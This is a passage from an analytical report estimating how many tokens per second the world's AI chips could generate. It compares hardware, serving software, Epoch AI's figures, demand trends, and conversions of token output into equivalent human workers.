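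A single software change can also have a large effect. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the popular serving program SGLang sometimes kept processing new input while users already receiving answers waited. Forcing it to alternate between processing input and generating answers raised output by 141%, but the median wait for a first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds, far too long for most users. For this reason alone, an estimate of token output based on one benchmark run can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

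Better software can also raise a single user's speed more than a larger domain does. According to SemiAnalysis, a single B200 server running TileRT served a GLM-5 user about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running conventional software.

### A better unit than the H100-equivalent

The H200 is the clearest example of why H100-equivalents (H100e) are a poor measure of token output, because Nvidia changed only the memory from the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, reports that the H200 has up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B.

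The next table gives each chip's specifications relative to an H100.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (H100e) | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips in one scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9,216 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 72 |

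Measured in H100e, a TPU v6e equals six H20s. But an H20 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of a v6e, and bandwidth usually limits decode, so neither measure ranks the two chips correctly for all work.

Li published Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November 2026. It is meant to combine these properties in one number. Epoch AI built it because inference performance can improve much more from one chip to the next than FLOP/s does.

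The index's factor of 1.9 between a 72-chip rack and an eight-chip server is far smaller than the ratios from AgentX and AA-AgentPerf, but it isolates the effect of the larger domain. The benchmark ratios also reflect newer chips, shorter number formats and better software. Because the index is modelled, it can't show how much bad software reduces a chip's output.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. Because 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, the average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At those rates, capacity for agent work doubles every five and a half months and 8-bit computing power doubles every nine months.

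This is faster than Epoch AI expected in May, when it used a timing model to estimate growth of about 3.4× a year for both short and long inputs. That model assumed all chips were in 72-chip racks and had no separate term for communication, so the estimate left out the gain from moving chips from small servers into racks. The gain is also partly temporary, because once nearly all new chips are in large domains, capacity for agents can grow faster than computing power only if memory or links keep improving faster than arithmetic speed.

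H100e remains a reasonable unit for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. For inference, converting H100e into tokens at a fixed rate overestimates the output of older servers and underestimates that of newer racks. The error is small when most of the stock resembles the chip used to set the rate, and it grows as the mix shifts away from that chip.

### Models shaped for one kind of chip

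A chip's output also depends on whether the model suits it, as Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued on a podcast in June 2026 (Chinese transcript by 龙, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*). Patel says that DeepSeek chose the dimensions of its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that its models run poorly on TPUs as a result. He considers the TPU an excellent chip, since it handles all of Google DeepMind's inference and almost all of Anthropic's pretraining. Anthropic's models suit TPUs because they are denser, meaning that they use a larger share of their weights for each token, while OpenAI's sparser models suit GPUs.

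The dimensions of a model's matrices affect its speed because a chip multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size. Recent TPUs use blocks of 256 by 256 numbers. If an expert's weight matrix were 384 numbers wide, it would fill one and a half blocks, and a quarter of the chip's computation would be wasted on padding. Blocks of 128 would avoid this waste. Sparse models also make it harder to keep a large arithmetic unit busy, because the unit needs many tokens and each expert gets only a few of those in a batch.

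Later results from Patel's own company suggest that Patel goes too far in extending the argument to open models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. All three chips used 8-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips could not use their faster 4-bit mode, and the requests were single questions instead of agent sessions. Three weeks later, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, wrote that TPUs and Amazon's new Trainium3 matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

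A model can have a low cost per token on a chip that suits it poorly if the chip is cheap, and Amazon gets its chips cheaply. But Chen and colleagues also credit Trainium3's design for the low cost. Engineers seem able to make at least some models designed around GPUs run well on other chips with enough work, and the large customers TPUs gained in 2026 have given engineers a reason to do it.

A bad fit between model and chip matters less for world capacity than these comparisons suggest. Google mostly runs its own Gemini models on its TPUs, and it can design those models to suit the chips. An estimate of how fast every chip in the world could run one particular model, such as Kimi K2.6, will therefore understate the output of chips whose owners would never choose that model.

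### Inference chips and older GPUs

Some chips add to the world's inference capacity but add little to its capacity for large training runs. The table lists three groups of chips from the late-2025 stock. We estimated the last column from standard bandwidth figures for each chip.

| Group | Chips | Share of the world's AI FLOP/s | Share of its memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e, v5e and older | 5.0 million | 15% | 9% |
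| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 1% | 9% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 2% | 3% |

The 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth for decode as 1.8 million H100s. An A100 has about 60% of an H100's bandwidth but only 30% of its 8-bit speed, so it too is more useful for decode than you would expect from its H100e. Google's inference TPUs, by contrast, have a smaller share of the world's bandwidth than of its FLOP/s. They have little fast memory, which is partly why they were cheap to build.

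Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in SRAM, which makes decode very fast for each user but limits how much each chip can hold. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would fill twelve Cerebras processors, or about 2,200 of Groq's original chips, which hold 230 MB each. Kimi K3 would need 34 Cerebras processors just to hold its weights.

Both designs have found large customers. Peake notes that Cerebras now serves OpenAI, and that Nvidia took over Groq's team in a $20 billion deal. By August 2026, racks with Nvidia's Groq-based LP30 chip were in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). OpenAI has also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports benchmarks in which it beats the GB300.

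Epoch AI estimates that all the smaller chip lines together make up at most 10% of world AI compute, so Groq and Cerebras probably still account for a few per cent at most. Their main contribution is speed for customers willing to pay for it. They would have to grow enormously to change the world's total tokens per second.

Amazon designed Trainium for training as well as inference, so it doesn't belong in this group, even though Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of these chips, by Peake's count.

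### Giving prefill and decode to different chips

*Heterogeneous Computing* argues that serving agents will require more varied hardware, and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill. Operators can also run a single stage of inference on a chip they already own.

We estimated how large the gain could be for a hypothetical operator that has ten H20 servers and seven H100 servers, and serves Kimi K2.6 to users who send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. We used Epoch AI's timing model at advertised speeds, with 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic and the earlier allowances for memory overhead.

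| Arrangement | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| H20 servers do both stages | 31,000 |
| H100 servers do both stages | 32,000 |
| Total without splitting | 63,000 |
| H100s do prefill, H20s do decode | 174,000 |

On their own, the H20s spend most of their time on prefill because they are slow at arithmetic. The H100 servers are much faster at it, but each has memory for only about 90 users, too few to keep it busy. After the split, the H100s no longer have to store each user's cache until the answer is finished, and each H20 server can generate text for 500 users at 35 tokens per second. The H100s have to send about 5 GB of cache per second to each H20 server, which an ordinary data-centre network can carry.

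The 2.8-fold gain depends heavily on the H100s' shortage of memory. If leaner software left room for 500 users on each H100 server, each server would reach about 20,000 tokens per second without splitting, and the gain would disappear. Splitting only helps when some of an operator's chips lack memory or bandwidth, and it can't raise output above what the chips' combined arithmetic allows. Real chips reach much less than their advertised bandwidth, so the H20s would need speculative decoding to give each user 35 tokens per second.

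Most measured results so far come from systems that split the stages between chips of the same kind. In AgentX, Nvidia's best racks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro all do this. Quilici and colleagues found that splitting the work between two AMD MI355X servers helped only slightly with many users and reduced performance at high speeds. The technique depends on good links and software, which an operator with a mix of old and new servers may not have.

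Nvidia also plans to split the work within a single layer by combining Rubin GPUs with Groq-based racks and separating attention from the expert layers. The GPUs would presumably store the large KV caches and compute attention, while the Groq chips hold the experts' weights in SRAM. Each token would have to cross between the two kinds of chip in every layer, so this only works when the chips are close together.

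## How many tokens per second could the world's chips produce?

If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 ran only a model like Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 25 billion tokens per second for users who send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. For users who send 128,000 tokens of new text, the total would drop to about 0.6 billion. Dividing the FLOP/s of Nvidia's newest chips by the model's FLOP per token gives 660 billion tokens per second for those chips alone, regardless of how much text users send.

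### Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025

In May 2026 Epoch AI applied its corrected timing model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s were enough for 48,000 racks and had about 40% of the world's FLOP/s.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Total output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
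| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Per person on Earth, that is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month. Four assumptions matter most:

- Every rack runs Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger, because its output tokens cost 7.5 times as much.
- Every chip is installed in a 72-chip rack and serves users all day. If installation takes three months, only about 2.5 million of the 3.4 million chips were running, and 20 billion becomes 15 billion.
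- The software is well tuned. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured in April 2026, the racks would write about 5 billion tokens per second instead of 20 billion.
- Every request is new, so the chips have to process all of its input.

The last assumption makes the 128,000-token figure too low for most agents, because they mainly resend text the model has already read. We ran the corrected timing model on the average step from the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, with most of the input in the cache. With speculative decoding, a rack would write about 50,000 tokens per second on such steps, and all the racks together would write over 2 billion. Without it, all the racks together would write about 1 billion.

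Long requests now make up most of the traffic on at least one large marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens that developers sent through OpenRouter to many companies' models. In October 2026 the average request from an agent had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. Epoch AI based its 8,000-token case on an older OpenRouter study, in which the average request had about 6,000 input tokens.

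### Where the other 640 billion tokens go

The 48,000 racks can do 4.2 × 10²² operations per second at 4 bits. Kimi K2.6 needs 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 660 billion tokens per second, 33 times Epoch AI's best case. The table splits that gap into three steps.

| Step | Output tokens per second | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s divided by FLOP per token | 660 billion | |
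| Count the eight input tokens behind each output token | 73 billion | 9× |
| Add attention and other smaller costs | 36 billion | 2× |
| Correct for real efficiency | 20 billion | 1.8× |

Most of the gap is therefore a matter of what the forecaster counts, because the simple method credits input tokens as output.

The gap grows quickly with longer inputs. At 128,000 input tokens, each output token comes with 128 input tokens, which alone cuts the estimate from 660 billion output tokens per second to about 5 billion. Attention, which accounts for most of the arithmetic at that length, and imperfect efficiency reduce that by another factor of ten, so simple division gives a figure 1,300 times too high.

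### The other 60% of the world's chips

We count each FLOP/s from the world's other chips as a quarter of a Blackwell's. Most older chips can't multiply 4-bit numbers, so they process the weights half as fast as a Blackwell with the same 8-bit speed. Many are also in groups of eight, which Li's index suggests roughly halves their capacity again. If we counted these FLOP/s in full, the three totals would rise to 50 billion, 15 billion and 1.25 billion.

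AA-AgentPerf measured an even larger discount. An H200 served about a sixteenth as many agents per H100e as a GB300, although poor tuning caused part of the gap. A quarter may also be wrong for Google's TPUs, which have large domains, though the older models have little bandwidth.

Our calculation below combines this discount with the usable shares estimated from memory capacity. Output is in billions of tokens per second.

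| Model | Chips counted | Usable share | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Blackwell only | 40% | 20 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | All but H100s, A100s and a few others | 78% | 25 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Nearly all | 98% | 27 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Blackwell only | 40% | 11 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Blackwell, most TPUs and some others | 60% | 12 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
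| Finnveden's 11-trillion-parameter model | Blackwell only | 40% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For K3, we scaled the arithmetic on the weights by active parameters (104 billion versus 32 billion). We scaled attention by the number of layers with a growing cache (24 versus 61), assuming each such layer takes the same amount of compute in both models. The last row leaves out attention, so its long-input figure is somewhat too high.

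The usable share matters little once it includes the Blackwells. Raising it from 40% to 98% adds only about a third to Kimi K2.6's output, and would add less than a tenth if the added compute were counted at a sixteenth of its FLOP/s. If all FLOP/s counted equally, the same change would more than double output.

K3 produces about half as many tokens as K2.6 when inputs are short, but slightly more when they are very long, because its more efficient attention then matters more than its extra active parameters. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens the world could get from it, unless we also know how long the inputs are.

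### From 23 million to 20 billion

Epoch AI's figure is almost 900 times Finnveden's 2023 figure, because of three differences. The racks have 42 times the 10²¹ FLOP/s that Finnveden assigned to inference, and Kimi K2.6 has 350 times fewer active parameters than the 11-trillion-parameter model. Together, these two differences would raise output almost 15,000-fold, to about 330 billion tokens per second. But Finnveden assumed that losses would cut output by a factor of 2, while the real factor is 33. This lowers the result about 16-fold, to about 20 billion tokens per second.

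Part of the rise in FLOP/s comes from using 4-bit speeds for the racks, whereas AI Impacts' count used mostly 32-bit speeds.

The smaller model makes much more difference than the extra chips. If the Blackwell racks ran Finnveden's model, they would process about 1 billion tokens per second, 47 times the 2023 figure. With short requests, about 120 million of those would be output tokens. Since 2023, developers have made much more capable models that use far fewer than 11 trillion parameters per token.

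### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4× a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 to 68 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch compared this with two signs of demand that had each grown about tenfold in a year. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

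Epoch AI concludes that the racks could have served all 5 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests. This seems too cautious, because the capacity figures count only output tokens, while the 5 billion almost certainly includes input. With input included, the racks could process 65 billion to 180 billion tokens per second, depending on request length, which is 13 to 36 times what providers were serving.

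A shortage could still be close, because much of this capacity isn't available. If half of the racks do research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, and the others run at the speed SemiAnalysis measured in April, capacity falls to between 8 and 22 billion tokens per second. If demand then grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in 5 to 18 months. Better software would delay that, and larger models would bring it forward.

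Epoch AI also considered what would happen if more people used AI as heavily as programmers at large technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers matched the Meta or Apple figures, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The racks can produce only 500 million per second with 128,000 tokens of new input, or about 2 billion if most of the input is cached.

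Later counts of tokens served are inconsistent. According to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), China passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, or 5.8 billion per second. That is more than some estimates for the whole world. *AI token demand shattering forecasts*, from the investment site I/O Fund, gives a world total of about 370 trillion a day, or 4.3 billion per second. In November, *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) reported a figure of 5 billion per second from the memory maker Sandisk. The counts must cover different services or use different definitions of a token, so none reliably measures how busy the world's chips are.

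Growth rates within one company are easier to interpret. Google said in its *Q4 earnings call* that customers were sending its models over 10 billion tokens per minute through its API, the interface that developers use, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the figure at almost 32 billion by October 2026. That is 4.6 times the 7 billion of a year earlier, which is much less than tenfold growth and only a little faster than the growth in supply. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about 46-fold over roughly the same period, from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion, but a small marketplace can grow that fast by taking customers from elsewhere.

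Forecasts for 2030 also imply growth slower than tenfold a year. Sandisk forecasts 317 billion tokens per second, which implies growth of about 2.8× a year. I/O Fund cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of nearly 120 quadrillion tokens a month, or 46 billion per second, which implies about 2.3× a year from mid-2025. If supply kept growing 3.4× a year until 2030, it would meet the demand in either forecast, unless models became much larger.

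Tokens are also an odd measure of demand. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than how much people use AI or what they get out of it. An agent that reads the same file a hundred times adds the file's tokens to the total each time, though most of them cost little if the file is cached. OpenRouter found that input made up 99% of agents' tokens, and that an uncached input token cost customers almost eight times as much as a cached one.

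Prices are another possible sign of a shortage. Epoch AI predicted that tokens from the largest models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between January and November 2026, while open models' share of tokens rose from 31% to over 70%. The shift to cheap models fits the prediction, but the average price can't show whether large models became more expensive, because both the mix of models and the share of cached tokens changed. Anthropic, however, has behaved like a company short of chips, cutting users' quotas at busy times and rewarding them for working at other times.

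### AI 2027: counting agents by memory bandwidth

Forecasters often convert token output into an equivalent number of workers to estimate how much research or other labour AI could do. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid automation of AI research. It measures the capacity for running agents by memory bandwidth, in units of 3.6 TB per second, roughly the bandwidth of one H100.

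In early 2027, the leading company in the scenario uses 6% of its computing power to run research agents, which comes to 400,000 H100e. These are 4,000 large inference chips of its own design, each with the speed of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200 and 17.8 TB of memory. The calculation for one chip goes like this:

1. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits.
2. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. With an average of 20,000 tokens each, that is enough for 440 copies of the agent.
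3. To write one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total. At 720 TB per second it can do this 45 times a second.

A thousand chips could therefore run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second each. If the company instead spread each copy of the model over ten chips and ran only ten agents on it, the same thousand chips would run 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens per second each. Dean chooses a point between these extremes and gets 300,000 agents at 230 tokens per second on all 4,000 chips. By the end of 2027, the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, and 10,000 chips run 600,000 agents at 430 tokens per second.

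Under this method, longer contexts reduce the number of agents. If each agent kept 100,000 tokens in its cache instead of 20,000, the chip would have room for only 88 copies, still at 45 tokens per second, and the number of agents would fall by a factor of five. Dean's caches, at 25 GB each, take up about 36 times as much memory per token as Kimi K2.6's, so a model with compressed attention could support many more agents.

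Arithmetic also limits token production, in addition to bandwidth. At 230 tokens per second each, 300,000 agents write 69 million tokens per second. With 10 trillion active parameters, that takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The 400,000 H100e can do only 0.8 × 10²¹ at 8 bits, or twice that if the chips run 4-bit arithmetic at double speed. Writing alone would then use 87% of the 4-bit peak, which is more than the 65% that Epoch AI found chips reach in practice and leaves no computing capacity for reading. A sparse model would need less, but the early-2027 figure still looks too high for a model with 10 trillion active parameters.

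The forecast also depends on a chip that did not exist when Dean wrote. A GB300 has about 0.9 units of bandwidth per H100e, while Dean's chip has two, so the same 400,000 H100e would have less than half the bandwidth on GB300s. Dean's forecast of the world's chips has held up better. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million sold.

### Counting workers by FLOP/s or by price

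Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference in 2025. At 5–30% utilisation, they could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so that much compute is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message count suggests about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gives a median of 19 trillion.

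The number of workers GPT-5 could equal depends on how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at around 380 words per minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But in tests by the research group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. An eight-hour workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

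An older method divides the same chips' computing power by that of a human brain, perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices instead of FLOPs to estimate how many workers the world's chips could match. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use seemed to replace 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour. Renting an H100 for an hour costs twice that, so one H100 would do the work of two people. Milkweed multiplied this by 4 million H100e and got 8 million workers, less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers. The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would match 32 million.

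The estimates are easier to compare per H100e:

| Estimate | Based on | Tokens per workday | Workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed only | FLOP/s and usage | 240,000 | 165 |
| Dean, early 2027 | Memory bandwidth | 240,000 | 62 |
| Epoch AI, combined | FLOP/s and usage | 240,000 to 8 million | 15 |
| Milkweed | API prices | Not needed | 2 |

We converted Dean's agents to people using Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per workday. Each agent runs day and night at 230 tokens per second, so it counts as 83 people. Dean's figure is within a factor of three of the one above it, even though the model is at least 33 times as large as GPT-5. This is another sign that the bandwidth method's estimate for early 2027 is too high.

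### How easily the number of workers changes

We can convert our world estimate in the same way. For the table, we use Kimi K2.6 with a usable share of 78% and assume that all of these chips run agents around the clock.

| Output tokens per workday | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 9 billion workers | 2.7 billion | 220 million |
| 800,000 | 2.7 billion | 800 million | 67 million |
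| 8 million | 270 million | 80 million | 6.7 million |

The largest number is over 1,300 times the smallest, with the same chips and model. Longer inputs reduce the number of workers by a factor of 40, and more tokens per workday reduce it by a factor of 33. Counting only the Blackwells would lower every number by about a fifth. The last column would be several times higher if most of the input were cached, as it usually is for coding agents.

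Epoch AI's FLOP-based method would miss most of the effect of long inputs, because it uses a fixed number of FLOPs per token and one range for utilisation. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that memory bandwidth usually limits decode on long texts, and suggests modelling bandwidth directly, as *AI 2027* did. The method also doesn't distinguish tokens the model reads from tokens it writes. If eight in nine of OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens were input, GPT-5 would write only about 2 trillion a day. That would be enough for 260,000 to 2.6 million workdays at the rates from METR's tasks.

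The number of tokens per workday is even harder to estimate than the number of tokens per second. It varies between tasks. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a translator's thoughts, but on a hard software problem it may need many times more than it would take to write out a programmer's. METR's figures come from software tasks, which are unusually easy to check. A long project may also need more tokens than the same number of hours split into short tasks, because the agent has to keep rereading its earlier work and correcting mistakes. In one set of AI research tasks that Milkweed cites, agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. Some runs fail and have to be discarded, so a finished job takes more tokens on average than a single run.

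These conversions don't show whether an AI can do a given job. Epoch AI applies its figure of 7 million only to tasks that current models can perform. But in AI research, even a very low count would be large compared with the human workforce. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, and the low end of its range for OpenAI alone is about 40 times that.
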